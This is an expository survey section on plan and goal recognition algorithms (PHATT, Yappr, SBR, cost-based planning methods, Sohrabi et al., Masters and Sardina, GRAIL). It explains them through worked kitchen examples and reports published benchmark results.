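PHATT finds the probability of a goal by weighted model counting. It computes a weight for every explanation, adds up the weights of those that contain the goal, and divides by the total:

P(G | O) = Σ P(e, O) over explanations e that contain G / Σ P(e, O) over all explanations e.

Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, give a formula for the weight that they describe as very similar to PHATT's. It has three factors, which correspond to the actor's three kinds of choice:

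P(e, O) = ∏ P(Gᵢ) × ∏ P(rⱼ) × ∏ 1/|Aₖ|.

The first factor is the product of the prior probabilities of the goals in the explanation. The second covers the methods, where rⱼ is a rule the explanation uses. If a task has several rules, the implementation treats them as equally likely. Every task in the kitchen has only one rule, so this factor is 1. If the library also had a rule for heating water in the microwave, each way of making tea would get a factor of 1/2. The third covers the order of the actions. Aₖ is the pending set just before observation k, and the actor is equally likely to pick any action in it.

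The paper is inconsistent about the third factor. It first describes a choice among all the actions the actor could perform next, which matches the pending set, but then counts only the rules that match the observed action. With that narrower count, the actions the actor passed over would not affect the weight, and the negative evidence from the space station example would disappear. The calculations below use the full pending set.

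Suppose tea, coffee and noodles each have a prior of 1/3. After fill-kettle, the tea explanation has a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 because get-teabag was also pending, and the coffee explanation has the same weight because get-filter was also pending. No noodle plan in the library contains fill-kettle, so noodles have a probability of 0 and tea and coffee have 1/2 each. If only one goal is allowed, observing get-teabag next raises the probability of tea to 1.

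With several goals allowed, the three explanations for fill-kettle and get-teabag have these weights:

| Explanation | Goal priors | Choices from the pending set | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tea | 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/12 | 85.7% |
| Coffee and tea | 1/9 | 1/4 × 1/4 | 1/144 | 7.1% |
| Two teas | 1/9 | 1/4 × 1/4 | 1/144 | 7.1% |

An actor with two drinks to make has twice as many actions to choose from, so any particular sequence is less likely. The pending sets therefore strengthen the priors' preference for smaller explanations. If the actor boils the kettle next, the probability of one tea rises to 94.7 percent, because boiling was the only action pending for a single tea but one of three for either pair. Pouring then rules out both pairs, because neither has a drink that is ready for water.

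When an explanation has two goals, the second goal appears only after the second observation, but the model assumes that the actor had both from the start. Whenever the program adds a goal, it must therefore go back and enlarge the earlier pending sets, which is why the last two rows have four choices at the first step.

### Yappr and the cost of copying trees

PHATT copies an explanation every time an action fits in more than one way, so it can produce an enormous number of trees. In their 2026 tutorial, Mirsky and colleagues, including Geib, say PHATT's limitation is that it must build the complete set of parses. Yappr (Yet Another Probabilistic Plan Recognizer) still builds all the explanations but makes each one much smaller.

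Geib and colleagues observed that PHATT only ever adds to the unfinished edge of a tree, which they call the frontier. The parts above the frontier play no role in deciding what fits next, yet PHATT copies them each time. Yappr keeps only the frontier, as a string of remaining steps with their ordering constraints. Before it sees any actions, it converts each tree fragment into a rule for rewriting strings. The kitchen's six fragments give these rules, with the ordering constraints left out:

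```
make-tea,     on fill-kettle  →  boil-kettle  get-teabag  pour
make-tea,     on get-teabag   →  heat-water  pour
make-coffee,  on fill-kettle  →  boil-kettle  get-filter  get-grounds  pour
make-coffee,  on get-filter   →  heat-water  get-grounds  pour
make-noodles, on get-noodles  →  add-water  microwave-bowl
heat-water,   on fill-kettle  →  boil-kettle
```

After fill-kettle, Yappr's tea explanation is the string "boil-kettle get-teabag pour". When Yappr observes get-teabag, it deletes that step, which leaves "boil-kettle pour". To represent two teas, it keeps the original string and adds "heat-water pour" for the second cup. If the agent later fills the kettle for the second tea, the last rule replaces heat-water with boil-kettle.

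Geib and colleagues compared the two programs on artificial libraries with 100 goals. Each plan had nine actions, and each task had two alternative methods. They varied only the ordering of the three steps within a task, and ran 100 plans for each type of ordering. The table gives the mean running times in milliseconds.

| Order of the steps in each task | PHATT | Yappr |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ordered | 40.7 | 7.4 |
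| First step fixed, others free | 19.3 | 6.6 |
| Last step fixed, others free | 192.7 | 20.3 |
| Unordered | did not finish | 15,728 |

With unordered steps, PHATT failed to finish within 30 seconds, or even within several minutes. The smallest times are approximate because the timer couldn't measure anything under 10 milliseconds, and the researchers recorded readings of zero as 5 milliseconds. Yappr is still clearly faster, but its time rises roughly two-thousandfold between fully ordered and unordered plans. It has to build as many explanations as PHATT, and smaller copies only make each one faster to build.

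The kitchen example shows why the case with a fixed last step is slow. Pour comes last, so the observer has to keep explanations with two teas or with tea and coffee until the actor pours. A fixed first step limits how many new plans an action could start, which leaves far fewer explanations.

Yappr can report the probability of each goal directly, but not the probability that the actor is using a particular method. It records which rules it applied and can rebuild the full trees from that record if asked. Geib and colleagues leave open whether Yappr would still be faster than PHATT if it had to rebuild many trees. They also let every action count as a goal, so that an action outside the known plans has at least an unlikely explanation. Kautz's Error event served the same purpose.

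Later systems made other trade-offs for speed. *SLIM* (2017), a paper on another library-based algorithm, describes an extension of Yappr by Kabanza and colleagues that computes upper and lower bounds on each goal's probability and uses them to discard unpromising plans. Like Yappr, it outputs only goals and their probabilities. Geib's later system, ELEXIR, stores pieces of plans with individual actions, much as a dictionary stores grammatical information with each word. The designer can select one action as the "head" of a plan, and the program doesn't consider the plan until it observes that action. If get-teabag is the head of make-tea, fill-kettle no longer creates a tea explanation, so the observer can't predict tea from the kettle alone. In an abstract in a report from the European project PACO-PLUS, Geib proposes heads as a way to control how many plans a parser has to consider.

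### How SBR marks a single copy of the library

SBR, a symbolic recognizer, avoids copying explanations. It keeps one copy of the plan library and marks on it where the actor could be at each moment. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka designed it in *Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition* (2005) to do a little bookkeeping for each observation and work out full explanations only on request.

The library is a graph in which vertical edges lead from a task to its steps and sequential edges lead from each step to the next. Any subtask that appears in two plans has a separate node in each, so the kitchen graph has two heat-water nodes, one under make-tea and one under make-coffee.

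For each observation, SBR first finds the steps in the plan library that match it. An observation can be a collection of features instead of a named action. A robot footballer, for example, might observe whether a player has the ball, whether the goal is visible and how far away the other players are. Checking each feature against every step in a large library would be slow, so SBR builds a decision tree beforehand that tests one feature at a time and leads to the matching steps. In the original version, the tree could grow exponentially with the number of features, because a step that didn't depend on a feature had to appear under every value of it. Avrahami-Zilberbrand (2009), in *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition*, added a separate branch for such steps, which in most cases keeps the tree's size proportional to that of the library.

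SBR then marks each matching node with the number of the observation, called a time stamp, and tries to mark all the nodes above it up to the top-level plan. A node can receive time stamp *t* if one of these conditions holds:

- It already has time stamp *t* − 1, so the actor is continuing the same step.
- A sequential edge leads to it from a node with time stamp *t* − 1.
- It is the first step of its parent, so no sequential edge leads to it.

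If any node on the way up fails the test, SBR removes the marks it has just made on that path. Avrahami-Zilberbrand gives a football example in which the first observation is a player moving into position. This step occurs in four places in the library. One must follow another step, so it fails immediately. Another is the first step of a plan to score, but scoring must follow an attack and none has occurred, so it fails one level higher. The remaining two belong to plans to defend and to attack, and both stay as hypotheses.

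With the fully ordered kitchen library and the observations fill-kettle, boil-kettle and get-teabag, SBR first marks fill-kettle with a 1 in both drink plans, along with the heat-water and drink nodes above it. It then marks boil-kettle with a 2 in both plans, because fill-kettle has a 1 in each. Get-teabag occurs only in make-tea, where the preceding step, heat-water, has a 2. SBR therefore marks get-teabag and make-tea with a 3, and nothing in the coffee plan gets a 3.

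An observer can now use the current-state query to find out what the actor is doing. SBR uses the paths marked 3 to determine that the actor is fetching a teabag to make tea. The coffee plan still carries marks 1 and 2, so at those times the same query would have returned coffee as well as tea. A series of current-state answers can therefore include plans that later observations rule out. To recover everything the actor has done, the observer uses the history query, which connects the marks into complete sequences and drops the coffee plan.

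SBR checks order using only the time stamps, not whether a step is complete. If the actor fills the kettle and immediately fetches the teabag, SBR accepts the second action even in the ordered library, because heat-water has time stamp 1. If the actor then boils the kettle, SBR rejects the action because the preceding step has time stamp 1, not 2. The same happens when an actor fills the kettle, gets out the noodles and returns to the kettle.

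Avrahami-Zilberbrand's later versions store the point at which an actor interrupted a plan and let the actor resume from there, if necessary within a time limit. They can also use the minimum and maximum duration of a step, and skip steps that the observer might have missed. The designer has to label the steps that can be missed, and can't choose the first or last step of a sequence. The recognizer can therefore handle a camera that sometimes misses get-filter, but not one that can't see the sink, because fill-kettle is the first step of heat-water. Allowing interruptions and missed steps increases the number of hypotheses.

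According to the tutorial by Mirsky and colleagues, SBR still has trouble with two plans of the same kind. It puts all its marks on a single make-tea branch, so it has no natural way to track the progress of two cups separately, whereas PHATT gives each cup its own tree.

### Ranking by cost instead of probability

SBR returns every hypothesis that fits, in no particular order. Avrahami-Zilberbrand ranks them by their expected cost to the observer. In her version of Charniak and Goldman's liquor store story, Jack enters with a gun in his pocket. The probability that he is shopping is about 89 percent, and that he is robbing the store about 2 percent. If the shopkeeper assigns a cost of 100 to a robbery and 0 to shopping, the expected costs are 2.2 and 0. Robbery therefore ranks first even though it is much less likely, which gives the shopkeeper a reason to watch Jack.

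In the version that runs on top of SBR, the designer attaches a probability and a cost to each transition in the library, such as a passenger walking away from a suitcase. SBR removes the hypotheses that don't fit, and the program calculates expected costs only for the rest. The costs affect how the observer responds to a hypothesis but provide no further evidence about the actor's plan.

### Comparing SBR with PHATT

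PHATT and SBR use different kinds of library, which made it hard to tell whether one was faster because of its algorithm or because it had an easier problem. *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2022) defines a common format with four parts: basic actions, complex actions, the complex actions that can be goals, and recipes. A recipe splits a complex action into steps and gives any constraints on their order. The paper also shows how to translate between this format and SBR's graph if there is a limit on how often a task can contain itself. SBR needs the limit because it writes out every possible plan in advance, including each permitted order of the steps.

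A library of this kind for TinkerPlots, a program that teaches statistics to schoolchildren, is highly recursive because students can repeat many of their actions. For a sequence of only four observations, SBR returned 2 explanations, while PHATT returned 6,000 even with the recursion limited to three levels.

For the speed tests, the researchers therefore generated artificial libraries on which both programs would return the same explanations. The baseline had 5 goals, 100 basic actions, two levels of tasks, three steps per task and two alternative methods for each, with all steps in a fixed order. They then varied the depth from 1 to 4, the number of alternatives from 1 to 4 and the number of steps from 2 to 5, averaging each result over 100 runs. They measured running time and the number of nodes each program created, because the number of nodes depends less than running time on how well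 the code is written.

Depth had the greatest effect on both programs. The number of alternatives affected PHATT more than SBR, because PHATT has to consider every alternative each time it extends an explanation. The programs also did their work at different stages:

| Stage | PHATT | SBR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first observation | Prepares tree fragments | Writes out the whole library |
| At each observation | Extends and copies explanations | Marks nodes and creates none |
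| When the observer wants full explanations | No further work | Connects the marks into plans |

SBR processed the observations in about a tenth of the time that PHATT needed. This helps most when the observer can prepare in advance and only wants to know what the actor is doing now. In the deepest libraries, however, SBR took so long to prepare that PHATT was ahead for the first observations. PHATT's processing time then grew exponentially with the number of observations, so SBR would eventually overtake it. Mirsky and colleagues expect PHATT to use less memory when the library is complex and the observer sees only a few actions.

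The complexity of SBR's history query is less clear. The paper's theoretical analysis gives a bound for SBR, including the history query, that grows linearly with the number of observations. But its discussion of the experiments describes the query as exponential in the worst case, though with slower growth than PHATT's. The measurements at depth 4 fit the second description.

The tested version of SBR trades the ability to recognize interleaved plans for speed. The researchers left 62 of 1,091 runs out of the speed comparison because their action sequences had an interleaved explanation. Such runs were most common in the libraries with four alternatives per task, where they made up 12 percent of runs. In two interleaved cases, SBR found 3 and 4 explanations, while PHATT found 4 and 5. The libraries were randomly generated, and people who cook or do housework may well switch between plans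 more often.

The researchers also kept all steps in a fixed order, because the programs would otherwise have returned different explanations. In the Yappr experiments, PHATT failed to finish when steps were unordered. The comparison therefore covers only problems that both programs can handle, and provides no evidence about how SBR would perform on the cases that are hardest for PHATT.

The tests led to an improvement in PHATT. SBR can look up an observed action in a dictionary to find the matching nodes, while PHATT was rebuilding its tree fragments for every observation. Mirsky and colleagues gave PHATT a similar dictionary so that it could store and reuse each set of fragments. This reduced its running time by up to 80 percent on complex libraries. The same change made little difference to SBR, which already found nodes quickly. The improved PHATT can still recognize interleaved plans,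 but it still has to copy an explanation whenever an action fits in more than one way.

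## How Ramírez and Geffner weighed goals by the cost of plans

PHATT and SBR can recognize only the plans that a designer has put in the library, so with the kitchen library neither can explain fill-jug. In 2009, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner that works out what an actor with each candidate goal would do. They used the cost of a plan to judge whether an actor might plausibly follow it. Their first method keeps only the goals with an optimal plan that fits the observations, so it assumes that the actor always follows a plan with the lowest possible cost.

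### Observations as extra goals

A planner has no input for observations. Ramírez and Geffner solved this by rewriting the observations as additional goals. For each observed action *a*, they add a fluent meaning "*a* is accounted for" and a copy of *a* that has the same preconditions, effects and cost but also makes the new fluent true. If the observer saw *b* just before *a*, the copy of *a* also requires the fluent for *b*, so a plan can only account for the observations in order. All the new fluents are added to the goal.

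Every plan for this enlarged goal corresponds to a plan for the original goal that satisfies the observations, and the reverse also holds. Let c(G) be the cost of an optimal plan for goal G, and c(G, O) the cost of the cheapest plan for G that satisfies the observations O. The second can't be lower than the first. The method keeps G exactly when

c(G, O) = c(G),

that is, when fitting the observations costs the actor nothing extra.

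Suppose the observer sees fill-kettle and then get-teabag. The optimal plan for making tea costs 4 whether or not it has to include both actions. The optimal plan for coffee normally costs 5, but 6 if it also has to include fetching a teabag. For noodles, the cost rises from 3 to at least 5 if the actor has to fill the kettle and fetch a teabag. Only tea remains a possible goal, because the observed actions don't raise its cost.

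In Ramírez and Geffner's example, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes 14 moves from the starting arrangement. The observer sees the actor lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. The actor can make all three moves and still spell "tray" in 14, but spelling either of the other words with those moves included would take longer.

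To compute the set exactly, they modified an optimal planner called HSP*. It first finds c(G), then searches for a plan for the enlarged goal, abandoning any partial plan that is bound to cost more than c(G). Optimal planning is slow, so they also tried two approximations. One modifies FF, a planner that looks for a good plan without guaranteeing the best, to favour steps that account for more observations. The other builds a "relaxed" plan for each goal without any search, ignoring that actions can make fluents false, and keeps the goals whose relaxed plans account for the most observations.

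They tested all three on 2,447 problems from four domains. In block-words, the observer had to work out which of about 20 words the actor was spelling. In grid-navigation, it had to find the actor's destination, and in IPC-grid+ the actor also needed keys to get there. In logistics, it had to infer where packages were going. The table gives average results when the observer saw half of the actor's actions. Agreement is the number of goals that both the approximate and the exact method kept, divided by the number that at least one of them kept.

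| Domain | Exact, seconds | Modified FF, seconds | Agreement | Relaxed plan, seconds | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-words | 1,288 | 23.7 | 73% | 0.35 | 84% |
| Grid-navigation | 2,053 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.56 | 100% |
| IPC-grid+ | 136 | 0.17 | 99% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Logistics | 997 | 0.61 | 87% | 0.27 | 91% |

The method that needed the least computation did at least as well as modified FF in every row, which is surprising because it never produces a real plan. However, agreeing with the exact method doesn't necessarily mean identifying the true goal. In these tests, the exact method always kept the true goal, because Ramírez and Geffner drew every observation from an optimal plan for it, but it often kept other goals too. When the observer saw a tenth of the actions in block-words, about one move, 10 of the 20 words remained on average.

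### From a filter to probabilities

A filter of this kind can't rank the remaining goals by likelihood, and a single wasted step can eliminate the true one. In their 2010 paper, Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an actor who walks across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations and reaches one by a slightly roundabout route. The walk doesn't match a shortest path to any of the six, so the 2009 method rejects them all.

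The new method uses Bayes' rule to assign each goal a probability. The difficult part is the likelihood P(O | G), and Ramírez and Geffner make two assumptions about it.

The first assumption is that an actor with goal G chooses among plans according to a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of plan π is proportional to exp(−β c(π)), where c(π) is the plan's cost and β is a positive constant. Each extra unit of cost makes a plan less likely by the same factor, exp(β).

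The second assumption is that the cheapest plan in a group stands for the whole group. Instead of adding up the probabilities of all the plans that satisfy O, the observer uses only the largest term, exp(−β c(G, O)). It does the same for the plans that do not satisfy O, the cheapest of which costs c(G, not O). An actor's plan either satisfies O or doesn't, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

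P(O | G) = exp(−β c(G, O)) / [exp(−β c(G, O)) + exp(−β c(G, not O))].

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator leaves

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ)), where Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O).

Δ is the lowest cost of a plan for G that contains the observed actions, minus the lowest cost of one that does not. When Δ is negative, avoiding the observed actions would have a higher cost than performing them, and the likelihood of the observations given G is above one half. The likelihood is exactly one half when Δ is 0 and falls towards 0 as Δ grows. If every plan for G contains the observed actions, the cost of avoiding them is infinite, so Δ is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1.

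The planner has to find two costs for each goal G. Ramírez and Geffner replaced the copied actions they had used in 2009 with a simpler encoding. Each observed action stays in the domain but gains a conditional effect that marks it as accounted for if the preceding observation is already marked. The observer then asks the planner for a plan that achieves G with the last observation marked, which gives c(G, O), and for one that achieves G with it unmarked, which gives c(G, not O). Any standard planner that supports conditional effects and negative goals can solve both problems without modification.

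### The kitchen in numbers

The table applies the formula to the kitchen, with β = 1 and equal priors.

| Observed | | Tea | Coffee | Noodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fill-kettle | Cheapest plan that fits | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| | Cheapest plan that doesn't | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| | Cost difference | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| | Likelihood | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| | **Probability** | **0.42** | **0.42** | **0.16** |
| fill-kettle, get-teabag | Cheapest plan that fits | 4 | 6 | 5 |
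| | Cheapest plan that doesn't | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| | Cost difference | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| | Likelihood | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| | **Probability** | **0.56** | **0.30** | **0.13** |

After fill-kettle, the plans that don't fit are the jug plans for the drinks and the microwave plan for noodles. Noodles keep some probability because an actor can make them with the kettle for one extra unit of cost. If the observer sees only microwave-jug, the 2009 method keeps no goal, while the new formula gives tea and coffee 0.41 each and noodles 0.18.

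In the second half of the table, the formula gives tea a probability of only 0.56, although somebody who has filled the kettle and fetched a teabag is surely making tea. PHATT gives tea a probability of 1 if it allows only one goal. The formula's figure is lower because of the order of the steps. An actor making tea could have fetched the teabag before filling the kettle, at the same cost of 4. That plan contains both observed actions but in the reverse order, so it counts as not fitting the observations. The lowest cost is therefore 4 both for plans that fit and for plans that don't, so the likelihood is one half.

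If the actor then boils the kettle and pours, the three probabilities do not change, even though the tea is ready. The tea plan that fetches the teabag first still costs 4. The lowest-cost coffee plan that fits the observations still costs 6, because the actor may have fetched the filter and grounds unseen. An observer that missed fill-kettle and saw only get-teabag would give tea a higher probability, 0.65, because every plan for tea includes get-teabag and so the likelihood of that action given tea is 1.

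Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that letting one plan stand for many is an approximation. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations, the formula treats fitting and not fitting as equally likely, although three of the four plans do not fit. They consider this reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones, and when the best plans that fit and the best plans that do not are unique or differ in cost. The tea example does not meet the last condition, because two of its three optimal plans fit the observations, and counting only the optimal plans would give 2/3 instead of 1/2.

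The posterior also depends on β. With β = 5, the likelihoods for coffee and noodles almost vanish and the posterior for tea rises to 0.99. With β = 0.1, the posteriors for the three goals are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. A high β means the observer expects the actor to avoid nearly all waste. As β approaches 0, the observations matter less and the posterior approaches the prior. With equal priors, changing β never changes the order of the goals. A suitable β also depends on the unit of cost, since measuring in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every difference by 60. Ramírez used β = 1 in his thesis and code and left the choice to whoever builds the system.

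### How accurate and how fast

Ramírez and Geffner tested the formula in six domains. Block-words, logistics and a grid with keys resembled the 2009 problems. They derived the other three by hand from other researchers' plan libraries. In the intrusion detection domain, the observer had to infer which servers a hacker was attacking and how. In the campus domain, it had to infer a student's activity from changes of location, and in the kitchen domain, which meal somebody was preparing. In these last two domains, the actors' hidden plans were suboptimal.

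A problem with 20 goals requires 40 runs of the planner. Ramírez and Geffner compared HSP*, which finds optimal costs, with LAMA, which can stop at the first plan it finds or keep looking for better ones until time runs out. The table gives averages over 15 problems per domain in which the observer saw half of the actor's actions. "Correct" means the true goal had the highest probability or tied for it.

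| Domain | Average candidate goals | HSP*, seconds | Correct | LAMA's first plan, seconds | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-words | 20 | 1,423 | 100% | 53 | 54% |
| Grid with keys | 7.5 | 203 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| Intrusion detection | 15 | 104 | 100% | 4.4 | 100% |
| Logistics | 10 | 813 | 100% | 5.4 | 100% |
| Campus | 2 | 1.1 | 100% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 219 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% |

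When the observer saw only a tenth of the actions, HSP* was still correct in every block-words and intrusion problem, in 75 percent of the grid problems, and in 88 to 93 percent of the problems in each other domain. LAMA matched these figures when it had 240 seconds per problem, except in block-words, where it was correct in 75 percent.

The planner's first plans were much less reliable in block-words. With them, the method never identified the true word from a tenth of the actions, and identified it in only 73 percent of problems when the observer saw the whole plan. The formula depends on the difference between two costs, which is often one or two steps, and a planner that stops at its first plan can easily overestimate either cost by more than that.

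Counting ties as correct also makes the method look more accurate than it is. In the kitchen domain, an average of 1.47 of the three meals ranked first even when the observer saw every observable action. A minute of computing for each new observation is too slow for an assistant that has to keep up with a cook, so later researchers looked for methods that call the planner less often.

### A simpler cost difference

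The 2009 paper had ended by suggesting a different measure, the cost of the cheapest plan that fits minus the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind:

Δ′ = c(G, O) − c(G).

Ramírez and Geffner rejected Δ′ a year later. They imagined an actor on a grid with no diagonal moves and three goals to the north, one of them straight ahead. The actor first moves north, which is on a shortest path to all three goals, so Δ′ is 0 for each. But every shortest path to the goal straight ahead starts north, while shortest paths to the other two can also start sideways. The move north is therefore more likely if the actor is heading for the goal straight ahead, and only the original cost difference reflects this.

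Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, showed that the two measures differ only in cases like this example, where every optimal path to G contains the observations. If some optimal path doesn't contain them, the cheapest path that doesn't contain them costs c(G), so the two differences are the same.

Masters and Sardina also question whether the original measure captures what Ramírez and Geffner wanted from it. They describe a grid in which one goal has two optimal paths and another has 3,003, and the observed actor is on a path that suits both. The observation should be far more likely for the first goal, but both formulas score the two goals equally. As with the teabag, a single alternative of equal cost reduces the original difference to 0.

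The simpler measure is much faster to compute. The cost c(G) doesn't depend on the observations, so the observer can calculate it in advance, and the planner never has to search for paths that don't match the observations. Masters and Sardina generated 990 navigation problems from maps of rooms and of the game *StarCraft*. On the room maps, with suboptimal walkers and the first half of the path visible, the original formula took 32 seconds per problem and the simpler one took 2.4. The two formulas gave identical probabilities, and the exceptional case never came up in the random problems.

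In the kitchen, every optimal plan for tea or coffee includes fill-kettle, so the original differences of −1, −1 and +1 for tea, coffee and noodles become 0, 0 and +1. If the observer keeps the rest of the 2010 formula, tea and coffee fall from 0.42 to 0.39 each and noodles rise from 0.16 to 0.21. The ranking stays the same and the loss is small here, but household tasks have many steps that no efficient plan can leave out, whereas open grids have thousands of equally short routes.

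Masters and Sardina add that the original formula fails when the observed route is the only one to a goal, because the cost difference is then infinite and their program couldn't normalize the results. This seems to be a problem with the calculation, not the model, since the likelihood in such a case is 1, as it was for tea after get-teabag.

For navigation, they go further and use only the actor's latest position, comparing the cost from there to each goal with the cost from the start. The route so far adds the same amount to every goal's total, so dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged. An airport could therefore work out in advance where in the terminal a given gate becomes the most likely destination, and watch only those places. This wouldn't work for kitchen actions, because observing get-teabag reveals one change to the state but not the rest of it.

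### Several plans and unreliable observations

All of these formulas require a plan to contain every observation, so a single false observation can distort the results. Suppose the actor fills the kettle and fetches a teabag, but the camera wrongly reports get-filter in between. A plan for making tea must now include fetching an unneeded filter, and a plan for making coffee must include fetching an unneeded teabag. Both cost differences are +1, so the two goals tie at 0.46.

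Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, let plans leave observations unexplained at a price. They give each plan π a combined cost

V(π) = c(π) + b₁ M(π) + b₂ N(π).

M is the number of observable fluents that the plan makes true but the record lacks, and N is the number of observations that the plan does not explain. The designer sets the penalties b₁ and b₂. The observations are fluents rather than actions because a sensor is more likely to detect that the kettle is full than to identify who filled it.

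To use a standard planner, Sohrabi and colleagues add two actions for each observation. "Explain" has no cost but requires the observed fluent to be true, and "discard" costs b₂. Any ordinary action that produces an unreported observable fluent costs b₁ extra. The planner must explain or discard the observations in order and reach any candidate goal, so a single planning problem covers all the goals.

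In the kitchen, suppose that the actor has finished and both penalties are 1. The sensors can detect water in the kettle and any teabag, filter, grounds or noodles, and they have detected the water, the filter and the teabag. The best tea plan has a combined cost of 5, from four actions and the discarded observation of the filter. The best coffee plan has a combined cost of 7, from five actions, the discarded observation of the teabag and the grounds that the sensors did not detect. The best noodle plan also has a combined cost of 7. The tie is broken because the sensors detected no grounds.

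This reasoning is less reliable while the actor is still carrying out the plan. Under Sohrabi and colleagues' definition, grounds count as missing whether the sensor overlooked them or the actor hasn't fetched them yet.

They also replace the single best plan with a sample. One version uses a "top-k" planner, which returns the *k* plans with the lowest combined cost, with *k* set to 1,000 in the tests. Another uses a planner that looks for plans that differ from each other. Each sampled plan then gets a weight of

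1 − β′ V(π) / Σ V,

where the sum covers the whole sample and β′ is a constant. After normalizing, the observer adds up the weights of the plans for each goal. It has a probability for every plan as well, so it can also estimate whether the microwave will be free.

Cost has only a weak effect on this weighting. With 1,000 plans and β′ = 1, each plan accounts for roughly a thousandth of the sum, so the weights are nearly equal. A goal's probability is then close to its share of the sampled plans, and cost matters mainly because it determines which plans are in the sample.

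No method did best in every domain. In Ramírez and Geffner's kitchen domain with two false observations added, the 2010 method ranked the true meal first in 0 to 14 percent of problems, depending on how much of the plan was visible, compared with 43 to 86 percent for the diverse planner and 14 to 57 percent for the top-k planner. In the campus domain, under the same conditions, the 2010 method did better than both, with 81 to 100 percent. In intrusion detection the top-k planner did worst, with 2 to 17 percent. Sohrabi and colleagues report an improvement in most domains when observations are unreliable, and they prefer the top-k planner for recognizing plans rather than goals.

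### Actors who waste effort

Even with accurate information, the observer can be wrong about the actor. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, the most common assumption in goal recognition is probably that actors behave optimally or nearly so. The 2010 formula was meant to relax this assumption, but Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that the formula responds to wasted effort in the wrong direction.

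Their definition of irrational behaviour does not depend on knowing the actor's goal. If one sequence of observations leads to a higher plan cost than another for every candidate goal, it is less rational whichever goal is the true one. In their example, the actor may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes wastes effort only if the goal is eggs or soup, but heating the oven wastes effort for all three. An observer that sees the oven go on should become less sure of its judgement.

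Under the 2010 formula, the observer becomes more sure of the leading goal when it sees wasted actions. Suppose the kitchen also has a wipe-counter action that costs 1 and has no bearing on any goal. Each time the observer sees it after fill-kettle and get-teabag, all three cost differences rise by 1. The likelihoods all fall, but the largest falls by the smallest proportion, so normalizing increases the leading goal's probability. Masters and Sardina prove that this happens whenever the waste is equal for every goal.

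Their correction has two parts. They replace the likelihood with exp(−β Δ), whose proportions stay the same when every Δ rises equally. They also let β fall as the actor wastes more effort:

β = R^γ, where R is the largest value of c(G) / c(G, O) over the candidate goals.

R is 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal and lower if it is wasteful for all of them. The constant γ controls how quickly confidence drops. With γ = 2, the probability of tea changes as follows.

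| Observed after fill-kettle and get-teabag | 2010 formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| wipe-counter once | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| wipe-counter three times | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Masters and Sardina also follow an actor that zigzags across a grid. The 2010 formula gives one destination a probability of 98 percent and, a little later, another more than 99. The corrected formula gives them 63 and 60 percent. The correction never changes the order of the goals, so the wrong guesses stay the same but with less confidence. Low confidence can still be useful, for example as a signal to call in a human.

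A formula that treats every detour as a loss of rationality also fails to account for inefficient motion that reveals a goal. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* discusses experiments by Berkovitz (2018) in which people often identified a goal quickly and correctly from motions that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones. An efficient path may fit several goals for most of its length, and exaggerating the motion can point away from all but one of them.

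### Actors who mislead, and actors with other costs

A deceptive actor deliberately takes unnecessary steps. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, call observations deceptive if they leave the true goal no more probable than some other goal. In the kitchen example, an actor who wants coffee can meet this definition by filling the kettle and fetching a teabag it won't use. The teabag adds one unit to the plan's cost, and the observer then gives tea a probability of 0.56 and coffee 0.30. The deception doesn't last if the observer sees every action. Get-filter makes the two drinks equally probable, and after get-grounds coffee has a probability of 0.66 and tea 0.29.

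The effect of early actions lasts longer if the observer uses each posterior as the next prior. The tie after get-filter then becomes 0.64 for tea and 0.35 for coffee. Masters and colleagues found a stronger effect when they repeated Ramírez and Geffner's roundabout walk with priors updated this way, as a wrong destination stayed ahead even after the actor had arrived at the right one. They present this as a model of how people cling to first impressions. The method is statistically wrong, because the likelihood at each step already covers the whole sequence, so the observer counts the early actions repeatedly.

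Other actors are perfectly efficient, but by standards the observer doesn't know. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the store take equally long, but this person always goes north first, through a park. If the person sets off eastwards, a cost-based observer can't tell which destination they are heading for, because east is an optimal start for both. An observer that knew the person always went to the store through the park would conclude that they are going to work.

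GRAIL learns such habits from recordings. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, to imitate actors who were pursuing that goal. It then picks the goal whose policy best matches the observed actions, without calling a planner. The researchers built a small grid version of the park example and gave each system the first 20 to 40 percent of a route. GRAIL scored 1, the maximum, on F1, a measure of accuracy. A recognizer that had learned efficient behaviour by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about the level of chance. When actors took shortest paths instead, that recognizer did slightly better than GRAIL's simplest version. The comparison didn't include Ramírez and Geffner's method, but that method also assumes that actors behave efficiently, which was the assumption that failed in the park example.

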